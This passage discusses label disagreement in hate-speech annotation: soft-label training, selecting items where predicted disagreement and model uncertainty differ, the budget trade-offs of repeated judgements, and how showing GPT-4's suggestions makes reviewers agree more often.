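where p is the student's probability for "hateful". This loss is lowest at p = 0.6, so the student learns that opinion is divided. Gruber and colleagues cite work by Peterson and colleagues (2019) in which image classifiers trained on such shares coped better with new kinds of images.

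Critics would also need to change, because high uncertainty may be correct for an item that people disagree about. Gruber and colleagues describe a method by Baumler and colleagues (2023) that predicts how much people will disagree about each item and selects the items where this prediction differs most from the model's uncertainty. A critic could use the same comparison to leave out items that are merely divisive. To separate mistakes from real differences of opinion, Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024) collected an explanation with each label and then had people judge whether the label was valid. This check adds a second round of human work.

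The main drawback of collecting several judgements per item is that fewer items get reviewed. A budget of 300 judgements covers 300 items once or 60 items five times. Even five judgements give a rough estimate: if 60% of reviewers would choose a label, the estimated share has a standard error of 22 percentage points. A team could ask two people first and add three more only if they differ, but on a comment that splits opinion 60 to 40, the first two will agree about half the time and make the comment look settled. Several judgements per item are therefore easiest to justify on a small test set or when the team is studying the range of opinion itself. If the labels have to follow one policy, such as a rule on whether quoting a slur counts as hate speech, the money is usually better spent on clearer guidelines.

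Reviewers also have to make their judgements without seeing the AI's answers. Without suggestions, the five workers studied by Schroeder and colleagues unanimously chose only 8% of the themes that GPT-4 had proposed. With GPT-4's answers highlighted on the screen, they unanimously chose 38%. Showing reviewers the AI's answers could therefore remove much of the disagreement that a team hopes to measure.
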